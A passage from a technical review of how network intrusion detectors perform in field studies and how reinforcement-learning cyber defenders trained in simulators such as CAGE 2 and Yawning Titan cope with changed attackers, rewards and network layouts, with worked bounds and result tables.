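Some benign triggers come from distribution shift. Another analyst described a sudden flood of ICMP traffic, which networks use for diagnostics. The SOC investigated and eventually learned that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling the team. An anomaly detector would probably have flagged this traffic too. Retraining it before finding the cause would have been risky, since an attacker can also cause a flood of ICMP traffic.

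Analysts' verdicts are not always right either. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, researchers showed 12 SOC employees actual alarms from their own SOC. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but could hardly ever justify their decisions correctly. Errors of this size matter when attacks are rare. Suppose attacks cause 100 of 10,000 alarms, and analysts judge 83% of both true and false alarms correctly. They will confirm 83 true alarms and 1,683 false ones, so the detector will appear to be right 18% of the time when the true figure is 1%. A field study therefore needs a second check on the alarms that analysts confirm.

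### Why missed attacks are hard to count

An operator who checks the alerts can work out a detector's precision. Since nearly all flows on most networks are benign, dividing the false alerts by the total number of flows also gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate. But if A is the number of malicious flows that the detector flagged and M the number that it missed,

detection rate = A / (A + M)

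and nothing in the alert log reveals M. Field studies can therefore measure false alarms far better than detection.

Alerts alone can be misleading, as a small laboratory test shows. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) compares a random forest with Suricata, a rule-based detector, on a labelled recording with 105 attacks. The random forest raised one alert, which was correct. Suricata found 61 attacks but also raised 97 false alerts. An operator who saw only the alerts would put precision at 100% for the random forest and 39% for Suricata, and would not know that the random forest had missed 104 attacks.

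Random samples of traffic contain too few attacks to reveal M, but incident reports give some of that information. Yang and colleagues had reports on 11 successful attacks from the whole period of the alert data. Zeek alerts had led the SOC to seven of them, although the log entries for two of those seven were missing. The other four involved stolen accounts, and the SOC learned of them from the account owners or through other channels. Seven out of 11 is 64%, but this is an upper limit because undiscovered attacks are not reported. If there were another 11 such attacks, the share would be 32%.

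Practitioners seem to have the same difficulty. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. When asked whether their tools often miss attacks, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral.

Two independent sources of discovery would allow a better estimate. If alerts reveal n₁ intrusions, other sources reveal n₂, and m intrusions are on both lists, the total is roughly n₁n₂/m. For example, if n₁ = 20, n₂ = 10 and m = 5, the total is about 40, so the alerts caught about half. However, a stealthy intruder is likely to escape both sources, which would make the true total higher. The supercomputing data don't allow this calculation because they give only one means of discovery for each attack.

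An organisation can also stage attacks on its own network and count how many its detector catches. The testers know how many attacks they staged, and the background traffic is real, but the result applies only to the attacks they chose and how they carried them out.

### How many research detectors can run at all

Detector software has to work before anyone can measure its performance on a live network. In *Expectations Versus Reality*, Hesford, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined 15 systems. Eleven came from academic papers with detectors to test, and the other four came from public code repositories or related work.

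Only small changes were made to the code, such as updating old library versions. Four systems ran, eight failed with errors, one came without code for the detector, and two were unsuitable. Someone with more time might have fixed some of the eight, but a security operations centre would have little reason to try.

Hesford and colleagues used recorded datasets, not live traffic, to test the four working systems: Kitsune, HELAD, a deep neural network and Slips, an open-source intrusion prevention system. The deep neural network had the highest average F1 and did best on BoT-IoT, a recording of attacks on internet-connected devices, but HELAD did best on another such recording. Knowing what kind of network a detector will protect may therefore not be enough to choose one.

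The version published a year later, by Huynh, Hesford and colleagues (2025), tested a partly different set of four systems on five datasets and again found no overall winner. NEGSC had the highest average F1, 0.81, while HELAD reached 0.99 on CTU13.

Husák, Manoj and Kumar (2024), in *Machine Learning in Intrusion Detection*, searched GitHub and found that the vast majority of projects could process only prepared datasets. They considered Slips the most mature open-source system because it can also read live traffic. They attributed the lack of results on speed and ease of use to there being very few prototypes and field studies. They knew of no long-term measurements that an operator could use to decide how often to retrain, although the ten-year study of recorded Japanese traffic gives some indication.

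### Why organisations rarely adopt them

For *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection* (2024), Dietz, Mühlhauser and colleagues interviewed people who deal with a monitoring-tool vendor's German business customers, and used the answers to describe six typical users. These include a support worker who handles tickets and needs to find the origin of a problem, and a compliance officer who checks that a tool meets legal requirements. The team then drew up 17 hypotheses about why research detectors go unused and checked them against papers from 2018 to 2023, with two reviewers for each paper.

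Dietz and colleagues argue that researchers tend to treat technical performance separately from users' needs. An alert with no explanation is hard to trust, and a company won't adopt a detector that conflicts with privacy rules or doesn't help its staff deal with attacks. This seems plausible, but a review of papers can only show what researchers leave out, not which omission led a particular company to reject a detector.

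Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed and interviewed practitioners. Only two of the 20 survey participants used tools based on machine learning. Interviewees mentioned false alarms, a lack of past data for training, and the absence of a body that could approve such tools for government networks. One analyst doubted that a model could learn normal behaviour at all, because people don't do the same things every day. These answers are at least four years old, so they are weak evidence of how many SOCs use such tools now.

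### Recent prototypes and vendors' claims

Two systems from 2026 have published error rates, but neither system's rates were measured on a live network. One is the hybrid of Suricata and a random forest, whose developers also ran five 60-second attack sessions in a laboratory. They attribute the random forest's poor results to the shift from benchmark data to deployment, and state that the tests do not show that it works in operation.

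The other is *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), an open-source detector for organisations with few resources. On a replayed botnet recording, its fast first stage caught all 646 attack events and wrongly flagged two of 12,077 benign ones, a false-positive rate of 0.017%. Both false positives came from the virtual machines used in the test. The developers expect them to disappear on physical hardware but have not verified this. On a second recording, the false-positive rate was 6.61%, about 400 times as high. A machine-learning second stage reportedly cuts false positives by a factor of about 500, but it rated only 12 events in the botnet recording as high-confidence attacks.

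Commercial detectors run on live networks, but Husák and colleagues found it hard to learn which methods they use. Vendors' figures are also hard to check. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a survey by Vectra, which sells detection products, in which 62% of alerts reportedly go ignored. The figure comes from staff's answers, so confirming it would require alert logs from security operations centres and records of which alerts analysts opened. If it is roughly right, error rates based only on the alerts analysts examine could be badly biased, because analysts presumably choose the ones that look most serious.

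Outsiders would need three things to check a vendor's claimed false-positive rate: the complete alert log for a fixed period, the number of flows in that period, and a definition of false positives that specifies how to count benign triggers and failed attempts. People independent of the vendor would then judge a random sample of the alerts. Checking a claimed detection rate would also require staged attacks that the vendor did not choose, or a list of incidents that the organisation discovered by other means.

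### Attackers' responses to a deployed detector

None of these field studies measured whether attackers changed their behaviour in response to a learned detector. The supercomputing data come closest, because the centre automatically blocked addresses that matched certain attack patterns. About 75% of the blocked addresses were active on only one day, while a few returned over weeks or months. The attackers behind the short-lived addresses may have given up or switched to new ones, and it's impossible to tell which from the logs. The address with the most active days (573) belonged to a scanner that an SOC member had set up to test the blocking system.

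To measure how attackers adapt to a detector, researchers would need records from before and after its introduction, preferably along with records from a similar network without one, because attackers' methods also change for other reasons. They would also need a way to find intrusions the detector misses, because its alerts would decline whether attackers had learned to evade it or had gone elsewhere.

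## How a reinforcement-learning defender fails when conditions change

A reinforcement-learning defender's actions affect what it sees next, so one mistake can lead to others. If it restores the wrong server, the intruder gains a turn, and the defender may then face a situation it rarely met in training.

### What can change

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, drew on a workshop with 25 specialists to describe how a simulator can differ from a real network. Some differences concern the hosts, users and attackers. Others arise when designers turn continuous network activity into turns, observations, actions and rewards. Most of these things can also change after deployment:

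- **Attacker behaviour, transitions and observations.** As described earlier, these change when a new attacker, firewall rule or sensor appears.
- **Available actions.** The operator may forbid the defender to restore a mail server during working hours. Even two versions of the same task can differ. CAGE 2 has 145 actions, but the MiniCAGE version that McFadden and colleagues used has 53, apparently because it has only one decoy action per host.
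- **Layout.** The CAGE 2 observation has four bits for each host, always in the same order. If the hosts are listed in a new order, the policy may defend the wrong machines. If a host is added, the observation gets longer and an ordinary neural network can't read it at all, a problem that graph-based policies try to solve.
- **Reward.** The factory may come to depend on a different server. A policy that has finished training will go on protecting the old one.

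Hicks and colleagues think that the main difficulty is formulating the defence problem well, and not the choice of learning algorithm.

### Why small errors compound

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, limits how much a policy's value can differ between a simulator and the real network. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, so that no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). The two decision processes have the same states and actions. Their expected rewards differ by at most ε_R in any state. For the transitions, take the probabilities of each possible next state in the two processes and add up the absolute differences. This sum, the L1 distance, is at most ε_T. Then

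|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

where V is the policy's value in one process and V̂ its value in the other.

Suppose the rewards are the same, γ is 0.99 and ε_T is 0.02. This error means that 1% of the probability has moved from some next states to others, which could happen if an attacker departs from familiar behaviour on one turn in a hundred. The bound is then 99, and the highest possible value is 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

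The bound is so large because it divides the transition error by (1 − γ) twice. Over a longer horizon, the two processes have more chances to diverge, and each divergence affects more future rewards. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in the reward do much less harm, since the bound divides them by (1 − γ) only once.

Lobel and Parr show that the classic bound is too pessimistic. It adds a further error of ε_T at every step, even after the two processes have nothing left in common. They track the overlap between the two distributions instead, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. This gives

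|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

or about 49.7 with the same numbers. No smaller bound is possible, which they prove with an example that has only two states. In network terms, suppose that in the simulator a clean network stays clean and earns 1 every turn. On the real network, there is a 1% chance each turn that an intruder gets in for good, after which the reward is always 0. The simulator is 99% right about each turn, but the chance that the real network is still clean after 100 turns is only 37%, and the policy's value is about 50 instead of 100.

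A defender trained in the simulator must also be compared with the best possible defender for the real network. This doubles the bound, because the simulator may overestimate the trained defender's performance and underestimate the best defender's. Even the improved bound allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100.

The bound grows with the range of rewards, as the version in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) shows explicitly, and CAGE 2 has penalties much larger than 1. Over 100 turns without discounting, the two-state example loses 37% of the range between the best and worst returns. An idle defender's return against B-line in CAGE 2 is −1,134, so 37% of the range there would be more than 400 points, while good defenders lose 10 to 20 points.

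This worst case assumes the intruder is never evicted. If the defender took five turns on average to evict the intruder, the network would be compromised only about 5% of the time. Small errors are therefore most dangerous when the change in conditions also stops the defender from evicting the intruder, for example by hiding the intruder or making the defender's usual response fail.

### How often research allows for change

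McFadden and colleagues ran searches in April and December 2025 that found 1,603 papers. They kept 66 that applied deep reinforcement learning directly to a security problem and had either appeared at a leading venue or been cited often. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for 11 methodological pitfalls, rating each pitfall as present, partly present or absent. They agreed on 81.5% of the ratings and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder rating when the evidence was unclear.

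Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8, including pitfalls that were only partly present. The published percentages imply an average of about 3.0 fully present pitfalls per paper.

Of the 66 papers, 34.9% failed to deal with changing conditions and 19.7% did so only in part. The other 45.5% either handled them adequately or studied a task where conditions do not change. The most common failing was to assume that other actors, such as the attacker, behave in a fixed way. Only seven of the papers are about autonomous network defence, and McFadden and colleagues do not publish ratings for individual papers, so the percentages for network defence could be quite different.

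In addition, 57.6% of the papers did not examine how much results varied between training runs, which makes it hard to tell whether a defender did badly because conditions changed or because of an unlucky training run.

### Which side moves first

To show the harm such omissions can do, McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE with proximal policy optimisation and changed one condition at a time. In one experiment, they changed whether the attacker or the defender moves first in each turn. The table gives average returns.

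| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first | Tested with both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Both orders | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

A defender trained to move first lost more than four times as many points when the attacker moved first, although the network, attacker and available actions were the same. A defender trained to move second lost only about five more points when it moved first.

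The asymmetry may come from how MiniCAGE handles a turn. Both sides choose their actions from the situation at the start of the turn. When the defender moves first, it acts on current information, but when the attacker moves first, the defender's response is one move out of date. For example, the defender may choose Remove because the intruder has only ordinary user access, but Remove fails if the intruder gains root control first. A defender trained with the attacker moving first has to learn responses that work despite the delay, and these should also work without it. McFadden and colleagues did not test this explanation.

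The defender trained only with the attacker first did better in the mixed test than the defender trained on both orders, −18.3 against −24.6, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Its worst case was also better, −21.0 against −28.4. Training only with the attacker first, the harder condition, seems to have prepared the defender for both orders.

Real attackers do not take turns, so a defender that relies on a fixed order of moves has learned a rule of the simulator that does not hold in any real network.

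### A different attacker, and the limits of mixed training

In the other MiniCAGE experiment, the defender always moved first and McFadden and colleagues changed the attacker. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Attacker in training | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
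| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Both | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

The defender trained against B-line lost over five times as much when it faced Meander instead, although Meander does less damage than B-line to an undefended network. It had presumably learned where to expect B-line rather than how to respond to intruders in general.

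The mixed-trained defender's worst result was −79.2, compared with −104.1 for the B-line specialist, but its loss against B-line was roughly double the specialist's, at 40.2 compared with 19.0. On the mixture, it led the B-line specialist by only 1.2 points, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, although McFadden and colleagues write that it outperforms both specialists there. Its worst result was also no better than the Meander specialist's, which was −79.0 against B-line.

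The averages in the last column are for an equal mix of the two attackers. If B-line made up more than about 54% of attacks, the B-line specialist would have the better average. Choosing between the two defenders therefore requires either an estimate of how common each attacker is or a decision to prioritise the worst case.

Better training may reduce the performance lost by training one defender against both attackers. Wolk and colleagues trained one policy on equal numbers of both attackers and searched for good training settings. Over 100 steps, it scored −17.0 against B-line and −22.8 against Meander, far better than the mixed defender in the table. The two studies used different versions of the simulator, so the comparison is rough. But the table's Meander specialist also did poorly against Meander, the attacker it was trained on, scoring −61.0 where the competition organisers' baseline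 scored −22.2. This suggests that the defenders in the table had not learned to handle Meander well.

The observation in MiniCAGE also records which hosts the attacker scanned earlier in the episode, so a well-trained policy should be able to tell the two attackers apart and respond to each differently.

In another experiment by McFadden and colleagues, mixed training had no visible downside. An agent searched websites for database vulnerabilities, some of them protected by input filtering. When it trained on both protected and unprotected sites, it found 41.1% of the protected vulnerabilities, compared with 29.8% when it trained only on unprotected sites. It found almost the same share of the unprotected vulnerabilities either way (88.5% and 88.7%).

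### An attacker that no defender has met

The winning entry in the CAGE 2 competition had one policy for the B-line attacker, another for the Meander attacker and a third that chose between them. Its total score over all attackers and episode lengths was −54.6, slightly ahead of the −57.1 scored by Wolk and colleagues' voting ensemble. The design works well against those two attackers, but it has no suitable policy to choose when a new one appears.

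Wolk and colleagues tested their defenders against an attacker that none of the defenders had trained against. Overall performance fell, even though the new attacker was less efficient than B-line and Meander. A weaker attacker can therefore do more damage than a stronger one if the defender has not trained against it.

Wolk and colleagues trained a defender whose alerts had no false alarms or missed detections, and told it which attacker it faced. Over 100 steps against B-line, it scored −14.9, worse than the −11.5 of the voting ensemble, which had neither advantage. They suggest that B-line's fixed path is so easy to anticipate that accurate alerts matter less. A high score against B-line may therefore reflect knowledge of its route more than skill at finding an intruder, and that knowledge is of little use against an attacker who takes another route.

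### A different network

Wolk and colleagues also tested their defenders on networks with reordered hosts or changed links. All the defenders did worse than on the original network, and how much worse depended on the type of change. Wolk and colleagues describe the defenders as sensitive to host information and to the path of the attack.

Reordering hosts does not make the network harder to defend. An analyst with an updated list could carry on as before, but a policy trained to restore "host 9" has not learned to find the same server elsewhere in the list. Changing the links between hosts alters the attack itself, because the intruder may now reach the operational server through hosts that used to matter little.

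An ensemble offers limited protection against either change, because a vote can cancel out a policy's errors only if most of the other policies don't share them. Wolk and colleagues combined up to 37 policies, which differed in their training settings and in how often they faced each attacker. But all of them had learned on the same network, so they probably shared the same assumptions about which position belonged to which host.

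### How the reward shapes the policy

Two defenders trained on the same network against the same attacker can adopt different strategies if they are rewarded for different things. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared the default CAGE 2 reward with much simpler ones. The "sparse positive" reward gives +1 when no host is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet, and 0 otherwise. Another version also subtracts 1 when the attacker disrupts the operational server.

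These defenders were each trained on a different reward, so comparing them by reward would be unfair. Bates and colleagues instead counted compromised hosts, both during and at the end of each turn. The count during the turn includes hosts that an attacker takes over and loses again before the turn ends, which the reward would not reflect.

Twenty-five defenders were trained with each reward in MiniCAGE, always against the B-line attacker. The table gives averages, and the first five rows are counts over 100 turns.

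| Measure | Default reward | Sparse positive | With penalty for disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 | 2.56 |
| Root access to the operational server | 8.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Root access to enterprise hosts | 21.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Restore used on user hosts | 16.3 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Restore used on enterprise hosts | 57.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Compromised hosts per turn | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
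| Compromised hosts per turn, worst 5% | 2.02 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| Default reward per turn | −0.99 | −1.37 | −1.01 |

Defenders trained with the default reward let the attacker reach the enterprise subnet before responding, while those trained with sparse rewards mostly contained it in the user subnet. Bates and colleagues attribute the default-reward strategy to the size of the penalties. Restoring a host incurs a penalty, and the benefit takes ten turns to offset it for a user host but offsets it almost immediately for an enterprise server. The default reward therefore gives the defender little immediate reason to stop the attacker at the user hosts, even though the attacker has to pass through them to reach the operational server.

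Defending close to the operational server leaves less room for error if an alert is late or the attacker gets an extra move. The table only partly supports Bates and colleagues' conclusion that the sparse rewards produce more effective and less risky defenders. The difference in compromised hosts is small, and with the sparse rewards the worst 5% of results are worse and the operational server was disrupted more often. Bates and colleagues suggest that this may be an exploration problem that better training settings could solve.

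The defenders trained with the default reward also scored poorly on that reward. They averaged −0.99 a turn, or about −99 over an episode, whereas the organisers' baseline lost 30.2 points against B-line in the original simulator. Bates and colleagues did not tune the standard training settings, so their results may show that the sparse rewards are easier to learn from. A well-trained defender with the default reward might behave differently.

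The case for sparse rewards is stronger in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator in which the attacker moves along a chain of up to 50 machines. With a fixed order of moves, defenders trained with the two sparse rewards averaged less than one compromised machine per turn, compared with 3.0 to 5.7 for those trained with detailed penalties. When Bates and colleagues trained and tested defenders with a varying order, in which the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, the averages rose to 4.5 and 6.9 with the sparse rewards and to about 12 and 13 with the detailed penalties.

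On the largest network with a varying order, the best of 25 defenders trained with each of the two sparse rewards left only 0.94 machines compromised per turn, while the best trained with detailed penalties left more than 27. But defenders trained with the better sparse reward averaged 18.0, so training often failed to find the good strategy.

A sparse reward can also fail if it depends on the wrong event. Bates and colleagues tested a reward that penalised only disruption of the operational server in MiniCAGE, or the loss of every machine in Yawning Titan. It did worst in MiniCAGE and, on average, in Yawning Titan. As a defender improves, these events become rarer, so it has less to learn from. Rewarding a clean network avoids this problem, but it works partly because each episode starts with the network clean or nearly so. A defender deployed after a serious breach might almost never earn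 the reward.

The default reward is also tailored to one network and the attacker's expected route through it. The penalty for losing an ordinary operational host is only 0.1 a turn, the same as for a user host, although the operational host is closer to the critical server. An attacker who went through those operational hosts would exploit a weakness that the defender had learned to tolerate in training. Bates and colleagues argue that a sparse reward would need no change to cover this route, but they did not test their MiniCAGE defenders against an attacker who took it.

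## Policies that work on networks of different size and layout

A policy that identifies each CAGE 2 host only by its position fails when the hosts change order. Several research groups have built policies that do not depend on the order or number of hosts. The evidence that these policies transfer to new networks is encouraging, although the test networks were sometimes more similar to the training networks than "new" suggests.

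### Why an ordinary policy fits only one network

An ordinary policy for CAGE 2 is a neural network with 52 inputs, four for each host, and 145 outputs, one for each action. Each input has its own weights, so the weights for inputs 33 to 36 are trained only on data about the ninth host. Adding a fourteenth host would require four more inputs and 11 more outputs, and the trained network has no weights for them.

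Padding a policy's input with empty slots for future hosts does not train it to use those slots, because the weights on an input that is always zero are not updated during training. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, add that the same slot may represent a different kind of machine on another network, so padding is unlikely to work even when the new network is smaller.

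King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much a policy can depend on the position of hosts in its input. They trained a policy that reads the CAGE 2 hosts in a fixed order, and it scored −57.3, summed over both attackers and three episode lengths. When they shuffled all the positions, it scored −1,950.7, compared with −1,999.4 for choosing actions at random.

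### A graph-based policy, step by step

A graph-based policy has no weights specific to a particular host. Suppose a laptop connects to a file server, which connects to a database, and the laptop has just raised an alert. The hosts are the nodes of a graph and their connections are its links. Each node has two features: a is 1 if the host has an alert, and c is 1 if the host is critical.

Each host then receives a message from its neighbours. In this example the message m is the largest value of a among them, so the file server receives 1 and the other two receive 0. The policy scores two possible actions on every host, using the same two formulas each time:

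Restore = 3a + c − 1

Analyse = 2m + c − 1

| Host | a | c | m | Restore | Analyse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| File server | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Database | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second laptop, added later | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The policy turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. With the first three hosts, it restores the laptop with probability 58% and analyses the file server with probability 21%.

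Now a second laptop joins the network through the file server. This adds a row to the table, but the formulas and the other scores stay the same. The probability of restoring the first laptop falls slightly, to 54%, because there are now eight options instead of six. The formulas have six weights regardless of the number of hosts, whereas an ordinary single-layer policy would need 42 weights for three hosts and 72 for four.

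Real designs learn the weights and give each host a list of numbers, h, instead of a single message. Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, update it in each round by

h′ᵥ = hᵥ + φ(hᵥ, max ψ(hᵤ))

where the maximum runs over the neighbours u of host v, and φ and ψ are small neural networks that all the hosts share. One round carries information across one link, so the database needs two rounds to learn of the laptop's alert. Too few rounds leave hosts hard to tell apart, and too many can make all their lists nearly the same. Nyberg and Johnson used two to four, after finding that one round did much worse.

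The example also shows how a larger network could cause a problem. If 30 quiet laptops were added instead of one, the probability of restoring the infected laptop would drop to 21%, even though every score would still be right. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action avoids this.

### What was new in the test networks

King and colleagues use message passing, as do Nyberg and Johnson. Symes Thompson and colleagues treat the hosts as a list of entities and process them with a transformer, which updates each host's numbers with a weighted average over the other hosts. The same learned weights work for a list of any length.

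*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) presents TERLA, which compresses the whole graph into 70 numbers and passes them to an ordinary policy. Dudman and Bull tested it on CAGE Challenge 4, a later competition in which five defenders each protect one segment of a larger network.

| Study | Trained on | New in the test | Score without retraining | Score of policies trained on the test networks |
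|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues, Yawning Titan | One random 40-host network | Links between hosts | 0.996 out of 1 | Not reported |
| King and colleagues, CAGE 2 | Standard network | Order of hosts | Within 2% of original score | Not needed, same network |
| Nyberg and Johnson, CAGE 2 | One reduced network | Number of hosts | −113 | −78 |
| Symes Thompson and colleagues, Yawning Titan | Networks of 10, 20 or 40 hosts | Number of hosts | Similar to the next column | Similar to the previous column |
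| Dudman and Bull, CAGE 4 | All five segments | Only which hosts were active | −2,048 | −2,773 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable because the tasks and scales differ. Reordering the hosts is the easiest test, since a policy that treats all hosts alike must produce the same output in any order. King and colleagues' result on this test confirms that their software implements this property correctly.

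### Transfer from a single network

The Yawning Titan test is harder. King and colleagues trained each policy on one random network and tested it on 50 others of the same size. They compared two graph policies: a "local" one that rates each host from its surroundings up to two links away, and one that also uses a summary of the whole network. A test score of 1 means that the attacker never took a host.

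| Policy | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy from earlier work | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph policy with a fixed host order | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Graph policy, local | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Graph policy with network summary | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.996 |

The second row shows that reading the network as a graph is not enough if the policy then puts the hosts back into a fixed order. King and colleagues write that both order-independent policies more than double the earlier scores, but with 10 hosts the local one barely improves on the ordinary policy.

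They suggest that the 40-host policies did best because a larger network provides more varied experience. This is plausible, but there was only one training network per size, so the result may also have been due to chance. The 40-host policy with a summary kept a near-perfect score on networks of up to about 50 hosts, but on larger ones its score fell faster than the local policy's.

On the standard CAGE 2 network, the policy with a summary scored −60.1, about three points worse than the version with a fixed order, so flexibility lowered the score only slightly. This policy appears to be the one that Potteiger and colleagues call KEEP and cite from a 2026 conference paper by the same three researchers.

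Adding or removing one host in CAGE 2 made little difference. Both graph policies performed poorly when King and colleagues added eight machines to the user subnet. The researchers did not train a policy on the enlarged network for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the drop in performance came from poor transfer and how much from the network being harder to defend.

### Comparison with policies trained on the target

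Nyberg and Johnson compared a graph policy with ordinary policies on the CAGE 2 network and six smaller versions of it, which they made by removing hosts one at a time. They trained the graph policy on the middle version only, and trained a separate ordinary policy for each of the seven networks. They trained all the policies against only the Meander attacker, then tested them against both Meander and the B-line attacker.

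The best graph policy scored −113 on average, compared with −78 for the specialised policies and −2,104 for untrained ones. These averages include the network the graph policy trained on. Nyberg and Johnson also counted the episodes in which the defender received no penalty. The table compares the specialised policies with the graph policy that did best on this measure. Network sizes are in nodes, so the full network has a size of 16, apparently 13 hosts and three routers.

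| Nodes in network | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 (training) | 12 | 11 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph policy, four rounds | 10% | 4% | 44% | 34% | 0% | 34% | 89% |
| Ordinary policy, trained on each | 49% | 0% | 77% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The graph policy already did worse than the specialist on the network it was trained on, so transfer can't explain all of its lower average. It did better than the specialist on two of the unseen networks, so the specialists' performance is not an upper limit.

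The changes were also mild. Nyberg and Johnson removed only hosts that neither attacker needed, so every version kept a working route to the operational server. Changing that route would test more of what the policy had learned.

Avoiding retraining saved no time in this case. Each graph policy took about 40 minutes to train, while seven specialist ordinary policies took about 28 minutes in total, at about four minutes each. Any saving would have to come from larger networks, or from networks that change too often to retrain in time.

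The two studies disagree about whether a summary of the whole network helps. In Nyberg and Johnson's tests, policies that used only local information scored better on average. In King and colleagues' tests on the standard CAGE 2 network, the policy with a summary scored two points better than the local one. Their local policy also did worse after they removed an enterprise server, because it rarely turned to defending the user subnet. Nyberg and Johnson's result is weak evidence against a summary because their scores varied so much between networks and test conditions.

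In the most favourable comparison, Symes Thompson and colleagues found that their transformer, tested in the Yawning Titan simulator, performed about as well on network sizes it had not been trained on as policies trained on those sizes. However, Yawning Titan has fewer kinds of action than CAGE 2 and gives less information about each host.

### What TERLA learns and what its rules decide

TERLA's policy chooses among five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a hand-written rule then finds the host. The rule ranks hosts with alerts for both a malicious process and a malicious connection first, then hosts with only a process alert, then hosts with only a connection alert. Because the rule chooses the host, the number of actions stays at five on a network of any size.

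If several hosts have the same rank, the rule picks the first in the list, so the order of the hosts can still affect the defence. For example, when the policy selects a malware check on the least compromised host and many hosts have no alerts, it will check the same host each time until an alert appears there.

Dudman and Bull trained one TERLA policy across all five segments and used a copy of it to defend each one. Four segments have up to 16 hosts and the fifth has up to 48. The copies averaged −2,048 over 100 episodes, compared with −2,773 for five separately trained TERLA policies, −2,825 for ordinary policies and −6,650 for no defence. This shows that one policy can serve segments of different sizes, but not that it can defend a segment it has never encountered. Training the policy on four segments and testing it on the fifth would have tested that.

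The shared policy may also have done better because it trained on all five segments at once, while each separate policy trained on only one. Dudman and Bull report how much scores varied between episodes but not between training runs, so an unusually good run could explain some of the difference.

### Random layouts and curricula

A policy that can run on any network may still have learned habits that suit only its training network. Domain randomisation discourages this by drawing a new network N for each episode from a distribution p(N). Training then looks for the policy π with the best average return J over all of them:

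maximise E[J(π, N)], with N drawn from p(N)

Symes Thompson and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of varied training from that of the architecture. They trained an ordinary policy and the transformer each in two ways, with one random layout throughout and with a new layout in every episode. The ordinary policy matched the transformer on a fixed layout but struggled to learn when the layout kept changing, even though the number of hosts stayed the same. Varied training alone is therefore not enough. Once the architecture lets a policy apply the same rule to every host, the policy can learn from varied layouts which rules hold on more than one network.

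CAGE 4 includes some of this variation, since each episode generates subnets with one to six servers and three to ten user machines. King and colleagues entered five graph policies in the competition, one per segment, and finished fifth overall and first among entries that did not rely on hand-written heuristics. They cite a review in which the organisers identified failure to adapt to the random networks as the main weakness of other learned entries.

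A curriculum also orders the training tasks, usually from easy to hard. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) introduced FARLAND, a training environment that lets designers gradually make the network more complex. Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues extended this idea in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025). They varied the network, the normal users, the attackers and the defender's goals, and after each round of training they tested the policy and adjusted the mix of tasks.

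Their policy keeps the same inputs and outputs throughout. They calculate that a network of 200 hosts would need about 3,000 separate actions, so they use general ones such as "re-image the web server", and each task includes a function that translates them into concrete commands. They also put the rewards of different tasks on one scale. If x is a quantity to keep near zero, such as the number of failed file transfers, the reward at the end of an episode is

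r = ½e^(−x²) + ½ if the defender met its goal, and r = ½e^(−x²) if not

so a successful episode always earns more than half a point and a failed one never does.

Molina-Markham and colleagues report that a policy trained this way needed fewer steps than one trained only on the final task, and did better under unseen conditions from the same family of tasks. They do not establish which mix of tasks produces the best defender. A policy trained on an average over p(N) can still fail on a network that is rare or impossible under p(N). *TIE Grammar* addresses the shortage of varied training networks with a program that generates realistic network structures.

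### What stays the same from one layout to another

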